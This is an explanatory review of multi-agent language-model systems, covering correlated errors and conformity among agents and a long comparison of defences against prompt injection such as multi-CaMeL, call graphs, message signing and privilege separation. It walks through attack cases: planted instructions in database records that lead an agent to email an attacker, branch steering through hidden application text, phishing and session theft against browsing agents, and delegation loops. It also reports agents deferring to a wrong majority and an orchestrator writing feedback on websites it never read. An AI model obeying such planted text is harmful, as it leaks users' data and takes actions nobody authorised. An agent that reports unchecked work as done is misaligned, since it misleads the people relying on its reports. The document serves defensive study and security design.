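*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents work separately and the software simply joins their answers. Centralised teams have an orchestrator, decentralised teams debate as peers, and hybrid teams do both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

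Their best-known finding is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by only 4.4. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed at 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as often. The third column of the table gives each arrangement's average failure rate divided by the single agent's.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Trace-level" error amplification |
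|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The larger numbers measure trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues define as the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents. They estimate it from the tokens in records of each run. This measure is hard to interpret for independent agents, which don't communicate and which the paper elsewhere lists as having no coordination failures. It also didn't significantly predict performance after the researchers accounted for other features of the systems, such as efficiency.

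The paper puts amplification at the level of whole tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which is slightly higher than its average completion rates imply. On either calculation, adding agents has a modest effect on average, but the effect varies widely between tasks. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis and 50.3% worse at planning in a version of Minecraft.

### Why agents agree on wrong answers

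Many systems ask several agents the same question and trust the answer if they agree. Agreement is good evidence that the answer is right only if the agents would probably have disagreed had it been wrong. Conformity and model monoculture both weaken this evidence. In conformity, agents start with different answers and discussion pulls them towards a shared mistake. In a model monoculture, agents run on the same or closely related models and may make the same mistake before they communicate.

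Reid and colleagues attribute conformity to companies training models to be agreeable to users. The same tendency can make an agent defer to other agents, and each agent that defers makes the majority look stronger to the next. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2025), one of the studies they cite, found a strong relationship between an agent's confidence in its first answer and whether it later conformed.

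In another case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents criticised one another's estimates, and the only correct view was lost under pressure to agree. A list of the agents' first answers would have informed the group better than the discussion did.

More capable models can make fewer mistakes and still be worse at correcting the ones that remain. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to capable models giving more persuasive reasons, which leads other models to defer to them more. A team of weaker models would not necessarily do better, since more capable models generally performed better in every arrangement in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

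Developers can prevent conformity in a vote by hiding the agents' answers from each other until all of them have answered. This doesn't prevent errors from monoculture, because if three copies of a model have learned the same false fact, they will repeat it even when they can't see each other's answers.

### A worked example of shared errors

Suppose a piece of work contains 1,000 errors, and each of three reviewers misses 10% of them. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a particular error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so on average one error gets through.

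Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are errors that all three miss. Those 50 errors always get through. Each reviewer also misses 50 of the other 950 errors, independently of the other reviewers, and the number of these that all three miss is 950 × (50/950)³, or about 0.14. About 50 errors therefore get through, or 5% of the 1,000.

Each reviewer still misses 10%, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal any difference. Adding reviewers of the same kind would barely help, because two of them would let through about 53 errors and a third would catch only two or three of those.

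Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two reviewers. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that each accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

*F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. In the worked example, ρ is about 0.47 for each pair of reviewers, so the formula gives 0.01 + 0.47 × 0.09, or about 5.2%, compared with 1% for two independent reviewers. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so a very accurate reviewer keeps the overlap small even if its errors are highly correlated with the other's.

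### How much models' errors overlap

Recent measurements of correlation between models aren't far below the figure in the example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Much of this came from a shared bias toward wrongly reporting a contradiction, which the judges did in about half of those 51 cases.

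The paper converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ, the standard formula is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can't raise that number above 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

Different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which Reid and colleagues cite, examined more than 350 models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions,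 at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Some of this overlap may come from the tests themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that both mostly made the same confident errors, even when the language models used more reasoning effort. The paper lists shared training, unstated marking conventions and disagreement among the human markers as possible causes. If the official answer is debatable, several good judges may all be marked wrong for the same reason.

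Using models from different companies reduces the overlap less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors, with an average correlation of 0.26 compared with 0.36 within families. But they accepted the same false claim almost as often, 8.9% of the time compared with 9.8%. With a second type of classifier, they did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. This can happen under the formula because a partner from another family may make more errors of its own, which can cancel out the benefit of lower correlation. The agents that searched for the missing list in AI Village also came from more than one company, so mixing models limits shared errors but does not rule them out.

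Average overlap probably understates the security risk, because an attacker can target the errors that all the reviewers miss. In the worked example, an attacker who found one of those 50 errors would get past all three reviewers every time.

Operators can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But this test finds only contradictions, so it can't distinguish two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one from two models that are right.

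### When review by other agents works

Agents can still be good at catching each other's mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested two remedies in a three-agent programming team: telling every agent that it could challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector that read and corrected all messages between agents. The team solved 76.2% of the problems when every agent worked normally and 43.3% when its coder was faulty. Challenges alone raised the faulty team's score to 70.7%, the inspector alone to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%, which recovered 96.4% of the lost performance.

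Review can be useful even when every agent runs on the same model, as in the team Huang and colleagues studied. They suggest that agents often know enough to spot another agent's mistake but are assigned only their own part of the task. The errors in the study were also fairly easy for reviewers to catch, because the researchers introduced them into one agent's work and the other agents had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. A false belief that comes from the model's training would be harder for its copies to catch.

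Obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones. In three of the six systems, performance improved when the researchers increased the share of errors in a faulty message from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Sometimes a planted error led a team to find a real one nearby. A review isn't an independent check if it relies on the author's own account of the work. In all six systems, a code comment saying that someone had already fixed a bug could persuade agents to accept code that was still wrong.

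Outside evidence helps a reviewer avoid this. The three-agent programming team could run its code through a compiler, and errors that broke the programming language's rules had little effect on the team. Errors that left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing caused more damage in most of the systems. A compiler can't detect those errors, but a test based on the user's original request might.

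In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The reduction was largest in financial analysis, at 31.4%, where agents could check structured numerical results. Orchestrators also reduced omissions caused by agents losing track of information, which affected 15.8% to 25.2% of the single agent's work but only 8.3% in centralised teams.

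Despite making fewer factual errors, centralised teams completed almost the same share of tasks as a single agent and took nearly four times as many turns. They did worst on the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before. To craft an item, one agent looked up a recipe that took a single search, a second checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary work, which was the crafting itself.

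## Keeping instructions apart from data and limiting which agent may call which

Agents that review each other's work can catch many mistakes, but an attacker can write text that looks right to them. Other remedies rely on ordinary software instead of an agent's judgement to control what an agent can pass to others and which agents it can call.

### Two channels between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to stop boundary laundering, in which an agent treats a stranger's text as an instruction because another agent passed it on. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL, which keeps a single agent's plan separate from the outside data the agent handles.

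A parent agent normally calls a child with a single piece of text. In multi-CaMeL, every call has a message and a set of variables. The message contains the instruction, which the child's privileged model uses to make its plan. The variables contain data, such as a summary or an email address. The privileged model can refer to variables by name in its plan, but it never receives their contents.

In the office system, the request to send Julie a summary of the applicants would work like this:

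1. The orchestrator's privileged model reads the staff member's request and writes a plan.
2. The database agent returns the applicants' records, and the interpreter labels them as the output of a tool.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarises the records. The summary still contains the planted instruction, and it inherits the label.
4. The orchestrator's program calls the notification agent. The message is an order to send Julie the contents of the variable "summary" on Slack, and the summary itself goes in the variable.
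5. The interpreter checks what the message was made from. No part of it depends on a tool's output, so the call goes ahead.
6. The notification agent's privileged model reads only the message and plans a single Slack message. The agent's program then fetches the summary and sends it.

Julie gets a summary with a strange sentence in it, but the attacker gets nothing.

| | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
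|---|---|---|
| What the notification agent's privileged model reads | The order, with the summary and the planted instruction inside it | The order alone |
| How the summary travels | As part of the instruction | In a variable |
| What the agent does | Messages Julie and emails the attacker | Messages Julie |

If the orchestrator's plan pasted the summary into the message, as it did in the original attack, the interpreter would block the call. Parent agents also have instructions to put tool results in variables, but the protection works even if they don't. The rule is that a message can't depend on the output of any tool, even one the company trusts.

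The interpreter also keeps each value's labels attached when the value passes to another agent, so security policies can use them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, explains that tracking a value from its source lets a policy consider where the value came from and how an agent is about to use it, as well as what it contains. With multi-CaMeL, the attacker's address would still have the database's label when it reached the notification agent, so a policy could require a person's approval before any agent emailed that address. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests with no policies, so they have shown that the design allows such checks but not how well they work.

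Agents can do useful work with data that their privileged models never read. In one test task, the agents had to identify which sensors on an industrial chiller were relevant to an overheating compressor. One agent listed the chiller's 12 sensors. The orchestrator passed the list in a variable to a second agent, which compared the sensors with a record of known faults and found ten that might be relevant.

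### Why the guarantee covers the whole hierarchy

The argument for multi-CaMeL's guarantee starts with the agent at the top of the tree, which plans from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so the messages that reach the agent's children also come from trusted information. The children plan only from those messages, so their plans depend only on trusted information too. The same reasoning applies at each level below.

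Replacing each call to a child agent with that child's plan gives one large plan for the whole system. Outside data can't add calls to this plan, so the system has control-flow integrity. This is consistent with the earlier proof that protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because that proof depends on outside text reaching a child's privileged model. In multi-CaMeL, the text can reach the child only in a variable.

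As expected, none of the 4,745 attacks on the five models in MultiAgentDojo succeeded, compared with nine when each agent had its own CaMeL. These were the same fixed attacks as before, so the argument above is better evidence than the 0.0% success rate.

### What attackers can still do

Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering, in which outside data affects which planned action a system takes. Suppose a manager asks the office system to invite every applicant with five years' experience to an interview and to reject the others. An applicant with less experience could hide text in an application that leads the quarantined model to report five years. The system would then send an invitation without any step being added to the plan, because inviting applicants was one of the two actions the manager had asked for.

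*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, offers a stricter standard that would rule this out, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It requires that changing the untrusted data not change the probabilities of the system's visible actions, except by affecting whether the system finishes. A system that met this standard with job applications as the untrusted data couldn't use their contents to decide whom to invite. The standard is therefore too strict for many ordinary tasks, unless a person or some trusted check approves the use of the data.

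Garby, Gordon and Sands also found a gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a plan sets a value to "approve" and changes it to "reject" if an outside document contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the line that makes the change never runs, so the interpreter may not record that the value depends on the document. A later message containing the value could then pass the check. In a case this simple, the attacker can only choose between words that the trusted model wrote, but the guarantee assumes that the interpreter records every dependency, which it currently doesn't do.

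Multi-CaMeL also applies only to hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to agents with several parents if every call started a fresh conversation, since an agent's memory of earlier calls might contain outside text. Peer networks and shared files are harder to cover. An agent may read a shared file without being called, so there may be no call for the interpreter to check. The researchers suggest that any such channel should keep instructions separate from data and preserve the labels, but they haven't built one.

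### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks the teams could still complete on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. They excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because nobody could complete them as written, for example because the data didn't exist. The table shows the share each team completed.

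| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL on each agent | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL on each agent | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
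| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

On AssetOpsBench, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the same two drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, not from separating the channels.

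Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest, which is fair for the strongest models but less so for the others. The 3.2-point average includes an apparent 6.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that is probably due to chance. Without that model, the average extra loss is 5.6 points. On MultiAgentDojo, the extra loss was 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than a third of the tasks they had still been completing.

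As when CaMeL was applied to each agent, most failures came from fixing the plan in advance. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the dates its parent requested and returned data for nearby dates instead. The parent's plan was already fixed, so the parent used the wrong data without checking. Fixing the plan to keep out an attacker's instructions can therefore also let ordinary errors through.

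A system can also complete a task without producing anything useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues present a multi-CaMeL run of the earlier request for feedback on Dora's and Eve's websites as an example of blocking an attack while completing the task. In that run, the orchestrator's privileged model wrote the feedback before any agent had visited the sites. It complimented Dora on her clean design and informative content, although her page contained little more than an email address. This was poor planning rather than a requirement of the protocol, since the plan could have had the quarantined model read the page and write the feedback.

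Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it will never see. They only need to do this once for each set of tools.

### How restrictive labels spread

Policies that use provenance can have another drawback, label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block harmless work. It didn't show up in these tests because no policies were in force. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their model, an agent that receives information takes on the more restrictive of its own label and the information's label, and its label never becomes less restrictive. Once the office orchestrator had handled private applicant records, everything it sent would count as private, including a lunch order.

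They simulated tasks with 20 tool calls divided among several agents, without running any language models. They measured the share of calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it, since a policy might block those calls. With five agents and four sensitive calls, this share was about five percentage points higher in a system built around one orchestrator than in an ideal arrangement, where agents that needed each other's results exchanged them directly. The share was higher because the orchestrator relayed information between the other agents and picked up their labels.

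Letting agents communicate directly reduces label creep but creates more links to monitor. If all *n* agents can communicate with each other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the ideal arrangement had some label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Removing a label means deciding that information is no longer sensitive or untrusted, and an attacker would want to influence that decision. CaMeL might have less label creep than the simulated systems because it labels individual values, not whole agents.

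### Permitted call graphs

Multi-CaMeL controls what an agent can put in a request. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents ControlValve, a defence that limits which calls agents can make. ControlValve first generates a graph of the permitted calls, then makes every run comply with the graph and with a rule for each call.

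In its simplest form, such a graph is a pair *G* = (*V*, *E*), where *V* is the set of agents and *E* is the set of permitted steps from one agent to another. Software allows a run *a*₁ → *a*₂ → … → *a*ₙ only if every step (*a*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ₊₁) is in *E*.

This would stop the attack in which a web page shows a false error and the orchestrator calls a code agent to fix it. Summarising a page requires a step from the orchestrator to the web agent and a step back, but no call to the code agent. Even if the orchestrator treated the error as real, it could not make that call. But the graph must not depend on the page's content. If the system could add steps in response to an error report, an attacker could use a false report to get the code agent added.

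The graph helps less when the task needs the dangerous agent. If a user asks the team to download and analyse data, the graph has to include the code agent, so protection depends on the rule for that call. A suitable rule might let the code agent analyse the downloaded file but not install anything. ControlValve generates these rules "zero-shot", without worked examples of rules for similar tasks. This saves developers from writing a policy for every task, but a rule can be too loose or too strict if the generator misjudges what the task needs.

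A graph of calls between agents would also miss the attack on the office system, because the orchestrator called the database agent and then the notification agent, exactly as the staff member's request required. The harmful step was the notification agent's use of its own email tool, which such a graph does not cover. A rule limiting the notification agent to one Slack message to Julie would have stopped it.

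### Checking whether a call fits the user's goal

Some defences, such as LlamaFirewall, check whether each call to an agent is related to the user's goal and likely to help achieve it. Jha and colleagues found attacks that passed these checks, even when advanced language models did the checking. They then proposed ControlValve, a less flexible defence.

Jha and colleagues argue that safety and functionality fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems. A useful team of agents has to take steps the user never mentioned, such as converting a file or looking for a page that has moved. A checker that rejects every unexpected step would stop this work, but one that accepts any plausible step would also accept an attack disguised as a fix. Jha and colleagues also say the conflict is worse because "alignment" with a goal has no firm definition and because the checker sees only part of what is happening.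 For example, it may accept a request to run a program without being able to inspect the program or the web page that recommended it.

Multi-CaMeL's results partly support this argument, since fixing plans in advance blocks attacks but also makes many ordinary tasks fail. How many fail depends on the model. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the AssetOpsBench tasks with multi-CaMeL, only eight percentage points fewer than without any CaMeL, so a good planner can avoid many of these failures by anticipating what might go wrong.

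### Four layers of defence

Paul and Nandy tested a combination of defences that doesn't require agents to fix their plans in advance. They used the same six-agent team as in their comparison of injection routes. Each of their 14 types of attack had 50 versions. The defences were:

- **Message signing.** Agents sign their messages and attach a record of which agents contributed to them. Recipients quarantine unsigned messages.
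- **Boundary filtering.** Software checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and a small classifier looks for instructions where there should be only data.
- **Scoped tools.** Each agent can use only the tools its role requires, and software outside the agent enforces the limit.
- **Anomaly detection.** A separate monitor looks for unusual recipients, volumes, content or sequences of messages.

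The table shows how often attacks succeeded with each defence alone and with all four. In the baseline, agents had only written instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Defence | Attacks in user input | Attacks in tool outputs | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
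| Boundary filtering | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The rates in the table average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types, so either the overall figure or one of the rates seems to be wrong. On either figure, the combination did much better than any single defence, mainly because each defence was weak against some kinds of attack.

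Restricting each agent to the tools for its role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside that role. Attacks in tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, because an attacker can do harm with the tools an agent is allowed to use.

Signing and filtering added only 225 milliseconds, or 4.7% of the running time, in a workflow with 15 messages between agents. False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. The filter's classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies independently to each message, about 30% of workflows with 15 messages would have at least one false alarm.

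The results probably understate the risk from a determined attacker. Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the agents' written instructions, then used the same fixed set to test the defences. They acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better. Much of the remaining 4.2% came from attacks in forms that were new to the filter.

### What a signature proves

An agent signs a message with a secret key, and recipients check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the message is true or that the signing agent hadn't been misled.

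In the office attack, the database agent could sign its report and the orchestrator could sign its request to the notification agent. Both signatures would be valid even though the messages carried the planted instruction, because those agents really sent the messages and nobody altered them on the way.

Paul and Nandy's results for tool outputs fit this limitation. Signing left the success rate of attacks through tool outputs at 43%, because the attacker's text reaches an agent before any agent has signed anything. Their results for messages between agents, where the success rate fell from 31% to 2.8%, are harder to explain. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents a compromised agent from planting instructions in its output, since injected text can't forge a signature. But a compromised agent could sign the message with its own key. The fall may mean that many of the test messages arrived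 unsigned, or that recipients used the attached records to reject some of them.

Signatures still stop an outsider from impersonating an agent and help investigators find which agent introduced a false claim. A recipient could also use the record of contributors to treat text from a web page more cautiously than text from the user, but only if software enforces the difference, as multi-CaMeL's interpreter does.

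### Could better training make this unnecessary?

The best argument against these defenses is that a team of GPT-5.5 agents resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without CaMeL. Adding multi-CaMeL therefore prevented no attacks on that benchmark, and it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.6% to 66.0%.

Training has also improved since then. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability in its tests.

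Attacks hidden in outside content were harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a 3.77% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on these indirect attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 0.21% for the next model, about one-eighteenth of that rate.

GPT-6 Astra also resisted bad instructions from other agents. In one test, a model doing a browsing task could find a message board with posts encouraging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never did. But this test covered messages from unfamiliar agents, and OpenAI says its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same software, which is the usual situation in a team.

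OpenAI's results also support Peters-Gill and colleagues' warning about GPT-5.5's perfect score, because GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5.

Human testers can miss weaknesses too. When OpenAI recreated the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues to test GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. In the original competition, some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may be able to reuse an attack developed on one model against another.

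Even when each attempt has a low chance of success, repeated attempts make it more likely that one will succeed. Gray Swan, the company that hosts the competition, tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks collected in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that processes thousands of outside documents could give an attacker many more than 15 attempts.

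Stronger models are also stronger attackers. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents search for successful injections in 100 scenarios. The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of the scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts, but in only 66% when they used their full budget. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attackers were trying to trigger harmless but irrelevant actions, so a deployed system might do better against a dangerous request. The researchers still conclude that developers should perhaps not rely on training alone.

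Many companies will also use less robust models than these. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections published in October, found that an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded across the models it covered, according to a model that judged the results.

The main problem at a handoff is missing information, and none of these tests addresses it. Suppose the notification agent receives a request to send a summary to Julie and a copy to an outside address. The staff member might have wanted the copy, or an attacker might have planted that part of the request. If the wording is ordinary, the agent can't tell which. Better training can make it suspicious of strange requests, but can't tell it where each part of this one came from. Multi-CaMeL avoids the problem by keeping the planted text out of the request.

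Structural defences don't make training unnecessary either. A quarantined model that resists injections is less likely to give a false answer that steers the plan to the wrong branch, and a call graph can't check whether a permitted request is wise. For a team of agents that only drafts documents for a person to review, a well-trained model may be protection enough, and the loss of completed tasks could outweigh the benefit of a guarantee. The case for structure is much stronger when agents can send money or private records, because one successful attack in thousands of attempts could do lasting damage. Better models may also make structural defences easier to adopt, since the strongest models in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests generally lost the least under multi-CaMeL's restrictions.

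## Dividing the trust domain so that one compromise reaches less

Multi-CaMeL and call graphs are meant to keep an attacker's text from taking control of an agent. Developers can also assume that some attacks will succeed, and divide the trust domain so that one compromised agent can reach less of the system. But dividing a system creates handoffs, which attackers exploit, and two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether the division makes the system safer.

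### Does splitting an agent make it safer?

Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, argue that splitting a web-browsing agent into several adds new risks. They identify seven properties of such teams that can help an attacker:

- Each extra agent is another place where hostile content can enter or something can fail.
- Agents may trust a colleague's message more than the same message from outside.
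- Each agent sees only part of the context, so it may not be able to tell whether a web address is the one the user meant.
- An attacker can divide a harmful action into steps that look harmless to the agents that perform them.
- Agents that share files or delegate to each other can leave the system in a contradictory state.
- Details and warnings can get lost each time an agent summarises a message.
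- Agents can delegate a task in circles until they run out of resources.

Malla and Siby measured the effect by giving a single agent and a team the same tasks, tools, browser and models. The single agent had every tool. The team had a dispatcher, a credential manager that alone could read saved passwords, and specialists in shopping, social media, forms, research and files. Any specialist could ask another agent for help. The attacker controlled only web content.

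In the phishing attack, an email led to a page that imitated Amazon's login page at a different web address. In the session theft attack, a forum post offered a false fix for a checkout error, and the fix sent the attacker the data that kept the user logged in. The third attack made two agents delegate a task to each other until the software crashed, so it could work only against a team of agents.

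Each percentage in the table comes from 36 runs. A third of the runs used normal instructions, a third added security instructions, and a third made the agents write a plan before acting.

| Model | Phishing, single agent | Phishing, team | Session theft, single agent | Session theft, team | Delegation loop, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% | 0% |
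| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 50% |

Averaged across the four models, teams did about 13 percentage points worse on phishing and 14 points worse on session theft. Most of this comes from two large differences, GPT-5.4's on phishing and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on session theft. Several of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 is the main exception, since a team of its agents gave away session data less often than a single agent did. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that most of the GPT teams' failures to complete the attack happened because an agent wrongly concluded that the system lacked a tool it needed, not because the team was more cautious. The same mistake would make a team fail at legitimate tasks.

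The phishing results show how little protection a separate credential manager can provide. The credential manager was the only agent that could read the saved passwords, but it entered the Amazon password on the fake page because the shopping agent asked it to. A browser's password manager normally checks that the page's web address matches the saved one before it fills anything in, but this agent had no such check.

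Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, found that splitting an agent made it much safer. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked on older email assistants, they found 649 that also worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then divided the work between a reader agent, which could open emails and save a summary but couldn't send anything, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only the summary.

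Only two of the 649 attacks (0.31%) worked on the pair of agents. When a single agent had to write its summary in a fixed format with labelled fields, 92 attacks (14.18%) still worked. Combining the two defences stopped all 649.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. A model can respond differently to the same attack, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed against the undefended agent on a second attempt. Cheng and Tsao also didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary, and they give no figures for how much ordinary work the two agents could do.

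The paper describes the separation as a hard constraint that holds whatever the model does. This is true of the reader, which has no email tool, but not of the actor. With both defences in place, 63.7% of the injections still left traces in the summaries. The actor ignored these traces, but nothing in the design forced it to.

Malla and Siby divided the tools among specialist agents but let the agents request each other's help freely, so an attacker who misled one specialist could still get at the others' tools. Cheng and Tsao tightly limited how the agent that read hostile text could influence the agent that could do harm. Splitting an agent therefore seems to improve security when it limits what one part can make another do, but to weaken it when it only spreads the same powers among agents that know less.

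*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) concludes that the structure of a pipeline matters about four times as much as the choice of model, but that ratio compares differences between types of attack (up to 25 percentage points) with differences between models (up to 7). The ratio doesn't compare one structure with another, so it can't settle this dispute.

### How much a smaller domain helps

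Suppose a system has six agents, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each one. If all six share a trust domain, the attacker can reach the payment tool by compromising any of them. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁶ = 11.4%

If only two agents can reach the payment tool, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02)² = 4.0%

This assumes that the other four agents can contact those two only through a gateway that carries no instructions. If the gateway lets a compromised agent's instructions through half the time, each of the four adds a 1% chance of exposure, and the total becomes 1 − 0.98² × 0.99⁴, or 7.7%, which removes half the benefit of dividing the agents.

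The benefit of the division also depends on the agents being compromised independently. If all six run on the same model and one attack compromises either all of them or none, the payment tool is exposed 2% of the time with or without the division.

The calculation also assumes that all agents are equally easy to compromise. In a good design they would not be, and which agents can make payments may matter more than how many can. If the two agents with payment access never read outside content and each has only a 0.2% chance of compromise, the exposure falls to 0.4%.

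### Separate permissions that can only shrink

*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists a single trust zone for all agents as a common mistake. It recommends grouping agents by role and risk, and letting groups communicate only along documented routes. An attacker who takes over one agent then can't connect directly to the rest.

A network boundary doesn't stop false information sent along a permitted route. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, an entry in a risk catalogue for financial firms, gives the example of a compromised customer-service agent that sends false customer details to a risk-assessment agent, which makes bad credit decisions as a result. The customer-service agent doesn't need the risk-assessment agent's permissions to cause this harm.

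Each agent should also have its own credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises against letting agents share an account or use the account of the person they work for. With separate credentials, a stolen password gives access to fewer systems, and investigators can see which agent did what. The company has more accounts to manage, though, and agents with narrow permissions may not know what the other agents can do, as happened in Malla and Siby's GPT teams.

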